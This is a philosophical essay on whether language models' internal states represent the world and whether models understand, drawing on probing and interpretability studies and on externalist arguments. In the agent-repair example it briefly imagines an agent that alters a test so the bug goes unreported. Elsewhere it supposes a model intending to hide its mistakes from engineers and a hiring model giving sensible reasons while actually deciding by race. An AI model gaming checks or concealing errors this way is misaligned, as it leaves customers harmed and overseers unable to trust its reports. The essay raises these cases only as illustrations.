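In 2021, Butlin doubted that predicting text could give a model's states functions that concern anything except text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could answer many trivia questions correctly, but it might have relied only on states that track which sentences are common. That would also explain why such a model repeats popular mistakes. Butlin was more hopeful about a chatbot built to diagnose patients, since whether a diagnosis is right depends on the patient's body.

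Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that language models can meet the function condition too. They start with information, which they consider the easier part. People wrote the training text in response to the world, so its patterns carry information about the world. This connection is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though their connection with it is also indirect.

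They accept that a model's immediate function is to predict tokens, but argue that it can acquire further functions that it carries out *by* predicting tokens. Their main argument concerns the later stage of training, when people compare a model's answers:

1. People choose the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers of the kind they prefer.
2. If they prefer the more accurate answer, success depends on how things are in the world as well as on the words.
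3. Training then favours internal states that help to produce accurate answers because they carry information about the things in question.
4. A state that training has favoured for carrying certain information has the function of carrying it.
5. So some states of such a model have the function of carrying information about things in the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with a simplified case in which judges rank a model's answers only by accuracy. The answers might be about the boiling point of water, for example. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the answers the judges prefer more probable and the others less probable, while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. The trained model may still sometimes get the boiling point wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't count this against their argument, because a state with the function of tracking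 something can fail to track it.

The third step is the most doubtful, because the judges reward what they *believe* is accurate. If they all believe a myth, training will favour it, and a state that tracks human opinion will lead to at least as much reward as one that tracks the facts.

A similar problem arises for animals. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Karen Neander held that certain states in a toad represent small, dark, moving objects, although toads with these states did better because they caught more flies. If we assign content to a model's states in the same way, they seem to represent what judges find convincing. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has, because they treat theories of content as scientific theories meant to explain what a system does. That seems reasonable for toads, at least in places where most small,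 dark, moving things are flies. But when judges share a mistake, what convinces them is not what is true, so states that represent what convinces judges would explain different answers from states that represent the facts. The argument that a model's states represent the world is therefore stronger if the judges look things up before choosing.

Another difficulty is that people start comparing the model's answers only after it has learned to predict text. Most of its internal states presumably exist by then, and the adjustment is meant to change the model as little as possible. The adjustment might not create any states that track water, but only give some existing ones more influence. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a function depends on why something *persists*. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept animals with hearts alive. Likewise, an old state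 could gain a new function if training kept it because it led to accurate answers. The reply is coherent, but a simplified case can't show whether any particular state has gained a function this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière also limit their claim to subjects on which the training emphasised accuracy.

The argument also implies that duplicates can differ in what they represent. If two teams happened to produce identical networks, one by rewarding accuracy and the other by rewarding elegant prose, the networks would give the same answers to every prompt, but only the first would have states with the function of tracking things. Swampman raises the same problem, and Dretske's answer can be given here too. In both networks, the activations explain why the model prints "100" now. The function explains only how the first network came to have activations with that effect.

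The 2023 paper *Meaning and understanding in large language models* raises a different objection, asking what a link between a model's states and the world would achieve if it were not evidence that the model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not claiming that models understand anything. But the link could still help explain a model's answers. If a state has the function of tracking the boiling point of water, we can explain a wrong answer as misrepresentation, whether or not the model understands the question.

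### Whether prediction alone could be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière also defend a more controversial claim, that learning to predict text can by itself produce states whose functions concern things in the world. People can describe a single situation in an enormous number of ways. Memorising each description would take a model far more capacity than keeping track of the situation and using that to predict what people would write. Since predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, training should push a model towards the method that needs less capacity.

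This gives us a reason to expect such states but doesn't guarantee that training will produce them. Shai and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with artificial data from a process that moved at random among hidden states and produced a visible symbol at each step. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the symbols alone. The network's activations formed a geometric pattern that matched the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. They also carried information about symbols beyond the next one.

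This experiment clearly meets the information condition, and it supports the claim that prediction can lead a network to develop states that track the hidden source of its data. But the source was a mathematical process the researchers had chosen. Ordinary text comes from billions of people writing for different purposes, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that prediction probably produces such states only in limited areas.

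### The Othello experiments

The best-known experiment of this kind involved the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over each other's discs. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on millions of games, each written as a list of moves, such as F5, D6, C3. The training data contained no rules or pictures of the board. According to Yetman, 99.99% of the best version's moves were legal.

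To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained the network again without a quarter of the possible games. When they tested it on positions from the full range of games, including the missing quarter, 99.98% of its moves were legal. A system that could only look up games it had seen would have failed on many of these positions.

The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. Goldstein and Levinstein report an error rate of 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board. But the activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probes could have learned enough of the rules to reconstruct the board from that list. So the researchers changed the activations to match a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed too.

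Nanda and colleagues soon found that the network encoded the board more simply than it had seemed to. It represented squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. When they switched a square from "yours" to "mine" in this encoding, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

These results are good evidence for both information and use. The function condition is plausibly met too, because the network learned to predict legal moves by keeping track of the board. But it's doubtful that the board is part of the *external* world. A computer can generate lists of legal moves without any physical board or discs, and the position is then just what the earlier moves and the rules determine. As Goldstein and Levinstein admit, the rules of Othello work rather like a grammar that permits some sequences and forbids others. Winograd's program also kept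 accurate track of blocks that didn't physically exist.

Later work also raised doubts about how unified the network's representation of the board was. Lin and colleagues (2024) found what they called a "bag of heuristics", a very large collection of local rules that together usually give the right result. Millière and Buckner add that the rules sometimes conflict. The states for individual squares can still meet the conditions on information and use, but the network may lack one consistent procedure that connects them.

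Also in 2024, Vafa and colleagues designed a stricter test based on a theorem about formal languages. Two lists of moves that lead to the same position should allow exactly the same continuations, while lists that lead to different positions should usually differ in at least one continuation. Checking only the next move can miss such differences, because two different positions may allow the same next moves. They applied the test to games, logic puzzles and finding routes through a city. Models that did well on earlier tests had internal models of varying coherence, and the results for city maps were negative.

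In one of Yetman's examples, Maha has to collect her children from school by an unfamiliar route, and she gets there without a map by taking every right turn. The rule might work from many places in the city, so someone who saw only her successes could easily think she had a map. If one of the turns were closed, she would be lost. A model may likewise give good directions without representing how the streets fit together, so accurate prediction isn't enough to meet the use condition. We would also need to find a state that carries information about the streets and show that it guides the directions.

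### Places, colours and rhymes

Other experiments have looked for states about real things. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes on the activations of Llama 2, a later Meta model, as it processed the names of places and events. Goldstein and Levinstein report that simple probes could recover where the places were and when the events happened. The locations the probes predicted looked much like a map of the world when plotted. The researchers also found individual units that reliably encoded position or date.

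This is strong evidence for the information condition, and it concerns real geography. But writers often mention neighbouring towns together, so a model might pick up information about location just by tracking which names occur together. Recovering the map also doesn't show that the model uses it when someone asks how to get from one city to another. To show that, researchers would have to change a city's position in the activations and see whether the model's answers about distances and neighbours changed accordingly.

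Patel and Pavlick (2022) studied colour by looking at what GPT-3 did. They gave it sixty examples that paired a colour's name with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. The examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part:

| Condition | Correct name among the model's three likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary codes | 34% |
| Codes rotated so that colours kept their relations to one another | 36% |
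| Codes paired with names at random | 13% |

The model can hardly have memorised the rotated codes, because people don't use them. Yetman concludes that it had learned how colours are related to one another. But the experiment measured only the model's answers, and Yetman argues that behaviour alone can't prove that a system has representations. The rotated codes also illustrate the familiar problem that structure alone doesn't determine what it represents, since the model did just as well when the whole arrangement of colours was attached to different numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that some other condition is needed to settle what a state refers to.

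In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, took to answer particular prompts. When the model wrote a rhyming poem, states for possible rhyming words became active before it wrote the line ending in the rhyme. It also answered some questions by combining separately stored facts. Its central states for a concept were the same in English, French and Chinese, and separate machinery produced the words in each language.

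These findings support the use condition in a deployed model, and the poem shows a kind of planning that nobody has found in the Othello network. The shared states also make it less likely that the model has only a state for the English word "water", since the same state would also be active for "eau". But the shared states might still track a pattern that the three languages have in common, and whether their function concerns the liquid depends on the arguments about training.

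Newer tools make it easier to search for such states. In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues described "activation oracles", language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These can reveal, for example, that further training has introduced unwanted behaviour. An oracle does not need a separate labelled dataset for each feature. But it is also far more powerful than a simple probe, so it is more likely to infer an answer that the original model never used, and its answers need to be checked by intervention.

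### Two verdicts

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They argue that the models meet five conditions drawn from different theories: their internal states carry information, affect their behaviour, support recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They leave open whether models also have beliefs and desires, partly because a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour.

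They compare selection in training to selection in evolution. Training keeps changes that reduce prediction errors, much as evolution keeps traits that help animals survive. They don't think it matters that an algorithm determines the direction of changes in training, whereas changes in evolution are random. They may be right, but Butlin's doubt was about what training selects *for*. They answer that representing the world is a means to predicting text. For example, a model would predict the words in a physics textbook better if it represented some physics. That is plausible, but Coelho Mollo and Millière thought the same claim would hold only in limited areas.

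Goldstein and Levinstein also take their evidence for the different conditions from different systems. The interventions on a whole board come from a network that played Othello, the map from Llama 2 and the colours from GPT-3. To show that a model has a state about water, we would need to find one state that carries information about water, changes the model's answers about taps and kettles in suitable ways when researchers alter it, and is in the model because it has tracked water. These experiments don't test any single state about an everyday thing against all of these conditions.

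Yetman defends the more limited conclusion that representations drive some of what language models do, and that the models don't always rely on something like a giant table of memorised answers. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it lets the system behave reliably in ways related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman doesn't say whether models represent the world or only features of text, and the account doesn't require that a representation could be wrong.

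Yetman leaves out error because accuracy and success don't always go together. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Another driver, whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else, will do perfectly well by staying on the highways. These examples do show that a correct representation doesn't guarantee success, but the second map is still wrong about the side streets, and we can say so only because it is supposed to show them. So the examples give us no reason to count something as a map if it couldn't be wrong about anything.

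Without the function condition, researchers can settle by experiment whether a state is a representation, and states in the Othello network easily qualify. But a state that carries information about water usually also carries information about the word "water", and in a text-only model both kinds of information may guide the same answers. Yetman can leave open which of the two the state represents, but anyone who wants to explain a model's answer by its relation to water has to choose. So far, the only grounds for choosing come from the disputed history of the model's training.

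## Whether the externalist standard can decide if a language model understands

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her shower weakens whenever someone runs the kitchen tap. The model answers that the two probably share a narrow pipe and that a wider one would help. She might say the model understood her problem, and she could mean several things by that.

Someone *understands a word* such as "pressure" if she can use it properly and follow other people when they use it, even if she doesn't know why pressure drops. Someone *understands a subject* such as plumbing if she sees how the facts about it fit together, so that she can work out what a wider pipe would do. A water meter *has information*, because its dial shows how much water the household has used, but it understands neither the word "water" nor plumbing.

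People, too, can understand a word without understanding much about what it refers to, or the reverse. Burge's patient understood "arthritis" well enough to have beliefs about arthritis, though he was badly wrong about the disease. A plumber who trained in Warsaw may understand pipes very well without knowing the English word "pressure". So philosophers who disagree about whether language models understand may have different kinds of understanding in mind.

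An externalist could argue about the chatbot like this:

1. To say that a model understands something is to explain its performance by inner states with content.
2. States with content explain performance only through their relation to the things they are about.
3. The model's states have no such relation to pipes or water.
4. So the model does not understand plumbing.

Someone could reject the third premise and say that the model's states do have the relation. It wouldn't follow that the model understands plumbing, because the second premise only makes the relation a requirement, and a system can meet one requirement while failing others. The externalist standard is therefore better for ruling out understanding than for establishing it.

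### Explaining performance by meaning

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, accepts something close to the first premise. Her *Functioning Criterion* says that a system understands language only if what its states mean helps to explain what it does. This criterion is fairly undemanding. A system can meet it even if only formal properties, such as patterns of activation, drive each step, as long as the best explanation of those steps has to mention meanings.

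Titus argues that language models fail even this test. People use words systematically, so how words are arranged in text correlates closely with what they mean. A system that tracks only the arrangement will therefore often produce sensible text. She calls this explanation the *Statistical Hypothesis* and prefers it because it is simpler.

One of her examples comes from an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice as a student. People tend to say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017, Bhatia found the same pattern in three older systems that represent words as lists of numbers. The numbers for Linda's description were closer to those for "feminist bank teller" than to those for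 "bank teller".

Titus replies that words like those in the description often occur near the word "feminist", so the systems didn't need to be sensitive to what it takes to be a feminist. People who find Linda a typical feminist are thinking about a kind of person rather than about which words go together.

This argument is convincing for Bhatia's systems, because engineers built them to record which words occur near each other. It is less convincing for later models, which have to generalise to new text, because calling their method "statistical" doesn't tell us how they do it. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) describes a vision system that labelled pictures of horses correctly because every horse picture in its data carried a watermark. A system that had learned the shape of horses would also have learned a statistical pattern, but it would do much better on a photograph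 without the watermark.

Titus can fairly say that people who explain a model's behaviour by meanings have to rule out other explanations. Even if researchers find inner states that seem to stand for the right things, and changing those states has the expected effects, they still have to show that an explanation in terms of word patterns does worse. She makes this point about a 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues of the language model BERT. Their version of BERT had been trained further on hand-labelled sentences that taught it to detect the kind of structure they were looking for, so the study tells us little about what training on prediction alone produces.

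### Kinds of understanding that come in degrees

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think that researchers have now found much better evidence inside the models. They start from the idea that understanding is seeing connections, and they distinguish three kinds:

- *Conceptual understanding:* the model has a single inner state that connects many different descriptions or appearances of one thing.
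- *State-of-the-world understanding:* the model links such states to record particular facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- *Principled understanding:* the model stops relying on separately memorised facts and finds a compact rule that connects them.

For conceptual understanding, their main example is a state that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responds when the input names the Golden Gate Bridge, describes it, mentions it in another language or shows a picture of it. It also responds weakly to some similar bridges, but it reaches its highest levels only for this one. When the researchers set the state to ten times its normal maximum, the model kept returning to the bridge whatever the topic. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

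Their evidence for deeper kinds of understanding includes an effect called *grokking*. For a long time, a network seems only to memorise its training examples. Then it suddenly starts to get new examples right, and typically becomes simpler inside as it does so. It is hard to see why this would happen if training only added more memorised patterns.

The bridge state partly meets Titus's demand. The explanation "It responds to the bridge" covers English descriptions, foreign ones and photographs, whereas an explanation by word patterns would need a separate account of each. Titus would probably answer that captions bring pictures and words together, and she classes systems trained on captioned images as statistical. But that explains how the state arose, and the state may still explain the model's answers now. A better reason for caution is that we can learn that a state matters by forcing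 it to ten times its maximum, but we don't learn much about how the model uses it in an ordinary conversation.

Evidence about particular facts is more mixed. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it didn't go on to name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome could have completed that sentence as well as given the travel advice.

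Budding thinks edits like this are preliminary evidence of *tacit knowledge*. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it doesn't state the rule anywhere but has an inner structure that corresponds to the rule and guides its behaviour. Behaving as if it followed the rule isn't enough, since several rules may fit the same behaviour.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that crude methods continue to operate in a model alongside better ones. If so, the question of whether the whole model understands may have no single answer. Titus suggests that a model can summarise an article by using signposts such as "I will argue that" and how often a term appears. She could be right about that even if Beckmann and Queloz are right about the bridge.

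### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an inner state would have to be like for us to treat it as a belief. They look for a way in which the model marks sentences as true or false inside itself, and they propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Standard | What the model's marks have to do |
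|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be right about subjects on which the model should have learned the truth |
| Coherence | Agree about "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and reverse when a sentence is negated |
| Uniformity | Work the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers |
| Use | Help to determine what the model prints |

One thought experiment illustrates what it means for a model to use an internal state. Someone asks the model what to take out in the rain, and it recommends an umbrella. Researchers then shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state.

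Current models do only moderately well by these standards. Probes for truth have failed on negated sentences, and Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that a model seemed to represent truth differently for positive and negative statements about cities.

Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave aside whether a model's states refer to anything, but their accuracy standard still depends on how the world is. They considered requiring only that beliefs be *reasonable* given the text a model had learned from, and decided against it, partly because true beliefs lead to success. By their standard, a model whose marks were perfectly coherent but nearly all wrong would have little that deserved to be called belief. Two identical models in different surroundings could then differ in how belief-like their states are, so the proposal is already partly externalist. An internalist might prefer the standard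 they rejected, which they admit could suit models trained on specially made text.

Measuring belief is also harder than finding information about truth. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that a probe could predict which sentences are true by detecting what the model wants, if those wants happened to correlate with the truth. They think degrees of belief might explain why a model can find its way around a simulated place, but patterns in language might explain it too, so they regard the evidence as inconclusive.

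One common method is to ask a model the same question many times and take the share of answers that agree as its degree of belief. But that share depends partly on a setting called *temperature*, which the user chooses. The network gives each possible next token k a score x_k, and turns the scores into probabilities with this formula, where T is the temperature:

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ_i e^(x_i/T)

Suppose a model is naming the director of *Fight Club* and gives Fincher a score of 2, Tarantino 1 and Coppola 0. It will answer "Fincher" about 67% of the time at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. Temperature affects only the last step, so everything the network computed before it is the same in all three cases. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, usually 1, may be the right one for measuring belief, but they still see no clear reason to think that the resulting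 figure measures it.

### Whether prediction is all we need

Some philosophers would say that looking inside the model is unnecessary. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, defend a pragmatist view. When we see a person running towards a bus stop, we say that she wants to catch the bus, because this lets us predict that she will wave at the driver. They think we may talk about models in the same way when it helps us predict their behaviour and get things done with them. Scientists might reasonably also ask for an explanation that is simple and fits other accepted theories, but not for proof of "real" understanding, which nobody can observe from outside.

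If they are right, the first premise is too demanding, and a relation to the world matters only if mentioning it helps us predict. This seems fine for the woman with the weak shower. She needs to know whether the advice is good, and it does no harm to say that the model understood her.

But we sometimes want to know why a model did something even when we can already predict it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and gives sensible reasons for its recommendations, but whose choices depend on race. Someone who took those reasons as its beliefs might predict well what it would say next and still be wrong about why it rejected an applicant. We can also inspect a model's inner states more easily than a person's. So the first premise is reasonable when we want to know why a model did something, though people often use "understand" in a less demanding sense.

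### The same weights on two servers

The second premise is the strong claim that an attitude explains nothing without a relation to the world. Language models allow a cleaner test of this claim than Twin Earth does, because engineers can copy them exactly.

Suppose a water company uses a language model to read its pressure gauges and operate its valves. The company runs the model on a live server and keeps an exact replica on a test server, with the same instructions, random numbers and *weights* (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model processes any input). One night the gauges show that pressure is falling in Mill Street. The live model writes that the main has burst and sends a command that closes valve 7. At the same moment, by coincidence, a simulator sends the replica identical readings. The replica goes through the same activations and prints the same words,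 but it isn't connected to a burst main or a valve.

| Question | Does one answer serve for both servers? |
|---|---|
| Why did the model print the order to close valve 7? | Yes, if the answer cites only the readings it received and its inner states |
| What would it have printed if the readings had been higher? | Yes |
| Was it right that the main had burst? | No |
| Why did the flooding stop? | No, since only the live server had any flooding to stop |
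| Why do its reports stay accurate from hour to hour? | No, since only the live server's readings depend on the mains |

Engineers rely on the first two answers whenever they test a copy. If they change an activation in the replica and the replica no longer sends the command to close the valve, they can be confident that the live model would have behaved the same way. An explanation that referred to the water in Mill Street would not help them make this inference.

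The last two questions are like the question of why a thirsty woman reached the lake. The live model's inner states explain why it gave the order, but the flooding stopped because the gauges depended on the pressure, those states depended on the gauges, and the order reached a valve. An internalist can include all these connections in the explanation without counting any of them as part of the model's mind.

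However, it would be odd to say that the live model understands water supply and the replica doesn't, because the replica would do the job equally well if the company swapped the two models' cables. A doctor still understands medicine when she practises on a dummy. So understanding a subject can't require being connected to an example of it at the time.

An externalist can reply that what matters is the past. But unlike the duplicates in Twin Earth and Swampman, the replica matches the live model because somebody copied it, so the two share whatever history training gave them. If training gave the live model states about water pressure, the replica has them too, and lacks only states about this particular main. Its report of a burst is then like the reports of Winograd's program about its imaginary blocks.

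### Chalmers's proposal

The replica raises a practical question for anyone who wants to record what a model is thinking. Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, in which a system would read a model's inner workings and list its most important attitudes as they change. A log for the water company might record the goal of stopping a flood and a judgement, with probability 0.9, that closing valve 7 will stop it. Chalmers stresses that a log has to record attitudes as well as concepts, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

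If content is broad, nobody can write such a log from the computation alone, because the same computation has different contents on the two servers. Chalmers suggests that people writing the log could use information about the system's surroundings, or record only narrow content, which he thinks may be enough for many purposes in interpreting AI systems. They could also combine the two methods, writing something like "the clear liquid around here" where they don't know what the liquid is.

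For many purposes this seems right. Suppose the engineers suspect that the model intends to hide its mistakes from them. They need to know what it is trying to do and what it takes to be true, and the answer will be the same on both servers. They may even prefer to examine the replica, since it can't cause a flood.

An externalist has two answers. One is that people also read logs to find errors. The entry "the main in Mill Street has burst" is correct on the live server but not on the other, and someone with only a narrow log can't tell the correct entry from the incorrect one.

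The other concerns how researchers would write the log. To find the state that goes with a burst main, they would probably train a probe on examples, and Chalmers himself points out that this requires knowing which examples are true. So they would use facts about pipes to identify a state that they then call narrow. He could reply that once they have found the state, they can describe it by its place in the computation. That is possible in principle, but the log is meant for people to read, and a list of such descriptions would be almost unreadable.

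Chalmers is a pluralist who thinks one event can have several good explanations, so he can accept that broad content explains some things. This is compatible with the moderate claim but not the strong one. If a narrow state explains why both models ordered the valve to close, a state can explain something without a relation to any particular valve. Defenders of the second premise could say that narrow content isn't really content, as Block feared, or that both models' states still depend on a shared past relation to water. Neither reply makes the live server's present connection necessary.

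### Reading about pipes and repairing a program

The third premise is about which systems have the relation. A model that has only processed text is connected to pipes through the people who wrote about them. Whether this connection gives the model's states a function that concerns pipes, rather than words, depends on the unsettled arguments about training.

A system that also receives images is connected to the world in another way. If someone sends it a photograph of the pipes under her sink, its input depends on the state of those pipes, even if nobody has described them. A system that uses tools can also try something, receive the result and discover that it was wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that language models had no robust ways of changing the world. That is no longer true of models whose developers let them run programs and act on the results.

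Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. A text-only model given only this description might suggest the most common cause, customers pressing the button twice. An *agent*, a model that can use tools over many steps, has access to the shop's program. It places a test order at noon, which produces one charge. It then sets the clock to just before midnight and places another, which produces two. It adds a line that records the time at each step and finds that one part of the program uses London time and another uses Paris time, so the program treats a single order as belonging to two days. The agent corrects the mismatch and repeats the midnight order, which now produces one charge.

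We can explain why the shop stopped charging people twice by saying that the agent located the fault. If the button had been to blame, the tests would have come out differently and the agent would have changed something else. A second agent might instead alter the test so that it no longer reports the extra charge. This agent may have coherent inner states and pass every check it runs, but its actions depend on the test rather than the fault, and customers would still be charged twice. A third agent might blindly guess the right correction. The shop would be just as well off, but we would have no reason to expect the agent to repair the next fault.

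Photographs and test results can connect a model to the world even though they reach it as lists of numbers, just as sight connects us to the world through nerve impulses. A sceptic might object that the numbers are only more text, but the connection comes from what the numbers depend on. The result of the midnight order depends on what the shop's program did, whatever people have written about other programs.

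Titus thinks her arguments apply to image systems too, because their training also relies on statistics about which things occur together. She may be right about their training, but the agent's relation to this fault came from what it did after training. Its general concept of a fault may come entirely from text, just as a reader may know tigers only from books until she meets one.

The repair is an unusually favourable example because a program is made of text. When the agent reads the code, it reads the thing it is trying to repair rather than a description of it. Reading code does not put it in contact with pipes. A single system can therefore have the required relation to one subject and lack it for another, so the third premise has to be assessed separately for each subject.

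### Mathematics and fiction

One objection to the externalist standard is that it seems to exclude too much. Numbers don't cause anything, so nobody can see or touch one, yet people understand arithmetic. They also understand stories about Sherlock Holmes, who never existed.

Fiction causes little difficulty for externalists, who can say that understanding the stories requires a connection to the books and to real things like detectives and London, much as Priestley's beliefs about phlogiston depended on his experience of burning. A text-only model has an excellent connection to the books.

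Mathematics is a harder case for externalists. Chalmers observes that theories based on carrying information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition, where theories based on use do better. An externalist who agrees that people understand addition because of how they use the concept has to explain why use isn't also enough for understanding water.

She can reasonably answer that a model can have in front of it all the steps that determine whether a proof is correct, but whether a tap gives water depends on what is in the pipe, which skill with the word "water" can't settle. But if she says this, she can no longer claim that the second premise holds for all states with content. Her answer also implies that a text-only model could have everything it needs to understand pure mathematics, even if it understood nothing about plumbing.

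### Thermometers

The standard also seems too permissive. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature more reliably than most people's opinions about it do. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, though he treats these as generalised attitudes that don't require a mind.

The externalist replies that she never said the relation was enough for understanding. A thermometer has one kind of state and does one thing with it. It can't connect the temperature with the weather or work out what would happen if someone opened a window, so it lacks what Beckmann and Queloz mean by understanding. It also fails Titus's criterion, which concerns how a system's meaningful states are related to one another.

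This is a good reply, but it means that inner organisation, not the relation to the world, separates the thermometer from a system that understands. Internalists have always said that inner organisation matters.

### Learning from other people

Most of what anyone knows about ancient Rome or the inside of the Sun comes from other people. If a historian can understand Rome through second-hand contact, it seems unfair to demand more of a language model.

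An externalist might answer that the historian has never met a Roman, but she has seen soldiers, walls and bread, and she uses that experience to understand what she reads. A text-only model has no such experience. Van Dijk and colleagues report a similar argument by Bisk and colleagues, who said in 2020 that a child can't learn a language just by listening to the radio, so we shouldn't expect a machine to learn one from the internet. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that text contains a good deal of information about things outside language, and that models partly recover it.

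The child and the radio show that people need more than words to *learn*, but not that a system which somehow learned from words alone would fail to understand. Someone blind from birth can understand a lot about colour, including which colours clash and why painters mix them, by listening to other people. She has touched and heard other things, so her case doesn't prove that a system could understand without any first-hand contact with the world. But it does show that we don't usually require first-hand contact with a subject before we say that someone understands it.

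A fair standard would apply equally to people and models. If it requires some first-hand contact with a subject, a text-only model fails, but an agent that reads test results may pass, at least for programs. If it requires only a reliable source, a text-only model can also pass on many subjects. Externalists haven't agreed on which of these their view requires, and the Twin Earth arguments don't settle the question.

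### Dependence on history

Finally, an externalist who relies on past relations makes understanding depend on history. Suppose a computer filled a file with random numbers that happened to match the weights of the water company's model exactly. The system would operate the valves just as well. If it understood nothing, nobody could discover this by testing or inspecting it without knowing where its weights came from.

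History does settle some questions of this kind. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, purely because of its origin. We care about that origin because the forger cheated somebody. But we care about understanding mostly because of what it enables someone to do, and the accidental network can do everything the trained one can.

An externalist might relax the requirement by letting current interaction with the world substitute for a missing history, as Shea did for Swampman. The accidental network might then acquire representations after reading gauges for some time, but only if the readings change how it operates. Engineers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, so anything it learns from the readings has to stay in the text it is processing or in external storage.

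She might also accept a history that belongs partly to other people. Suppose a country moves its capital, and engineers edit a model's weights so that it names the new one. The model has never processed a sentence about the move. It gives the right answer because the engineers knew where the capital was, and getting the answer this way seems no worse than being told it. But if such a history is enough, copying and editing can supply it as well as learning can, and the requirement excludes almost nothing except networks that formed by accident, which nobody has yet encountered.
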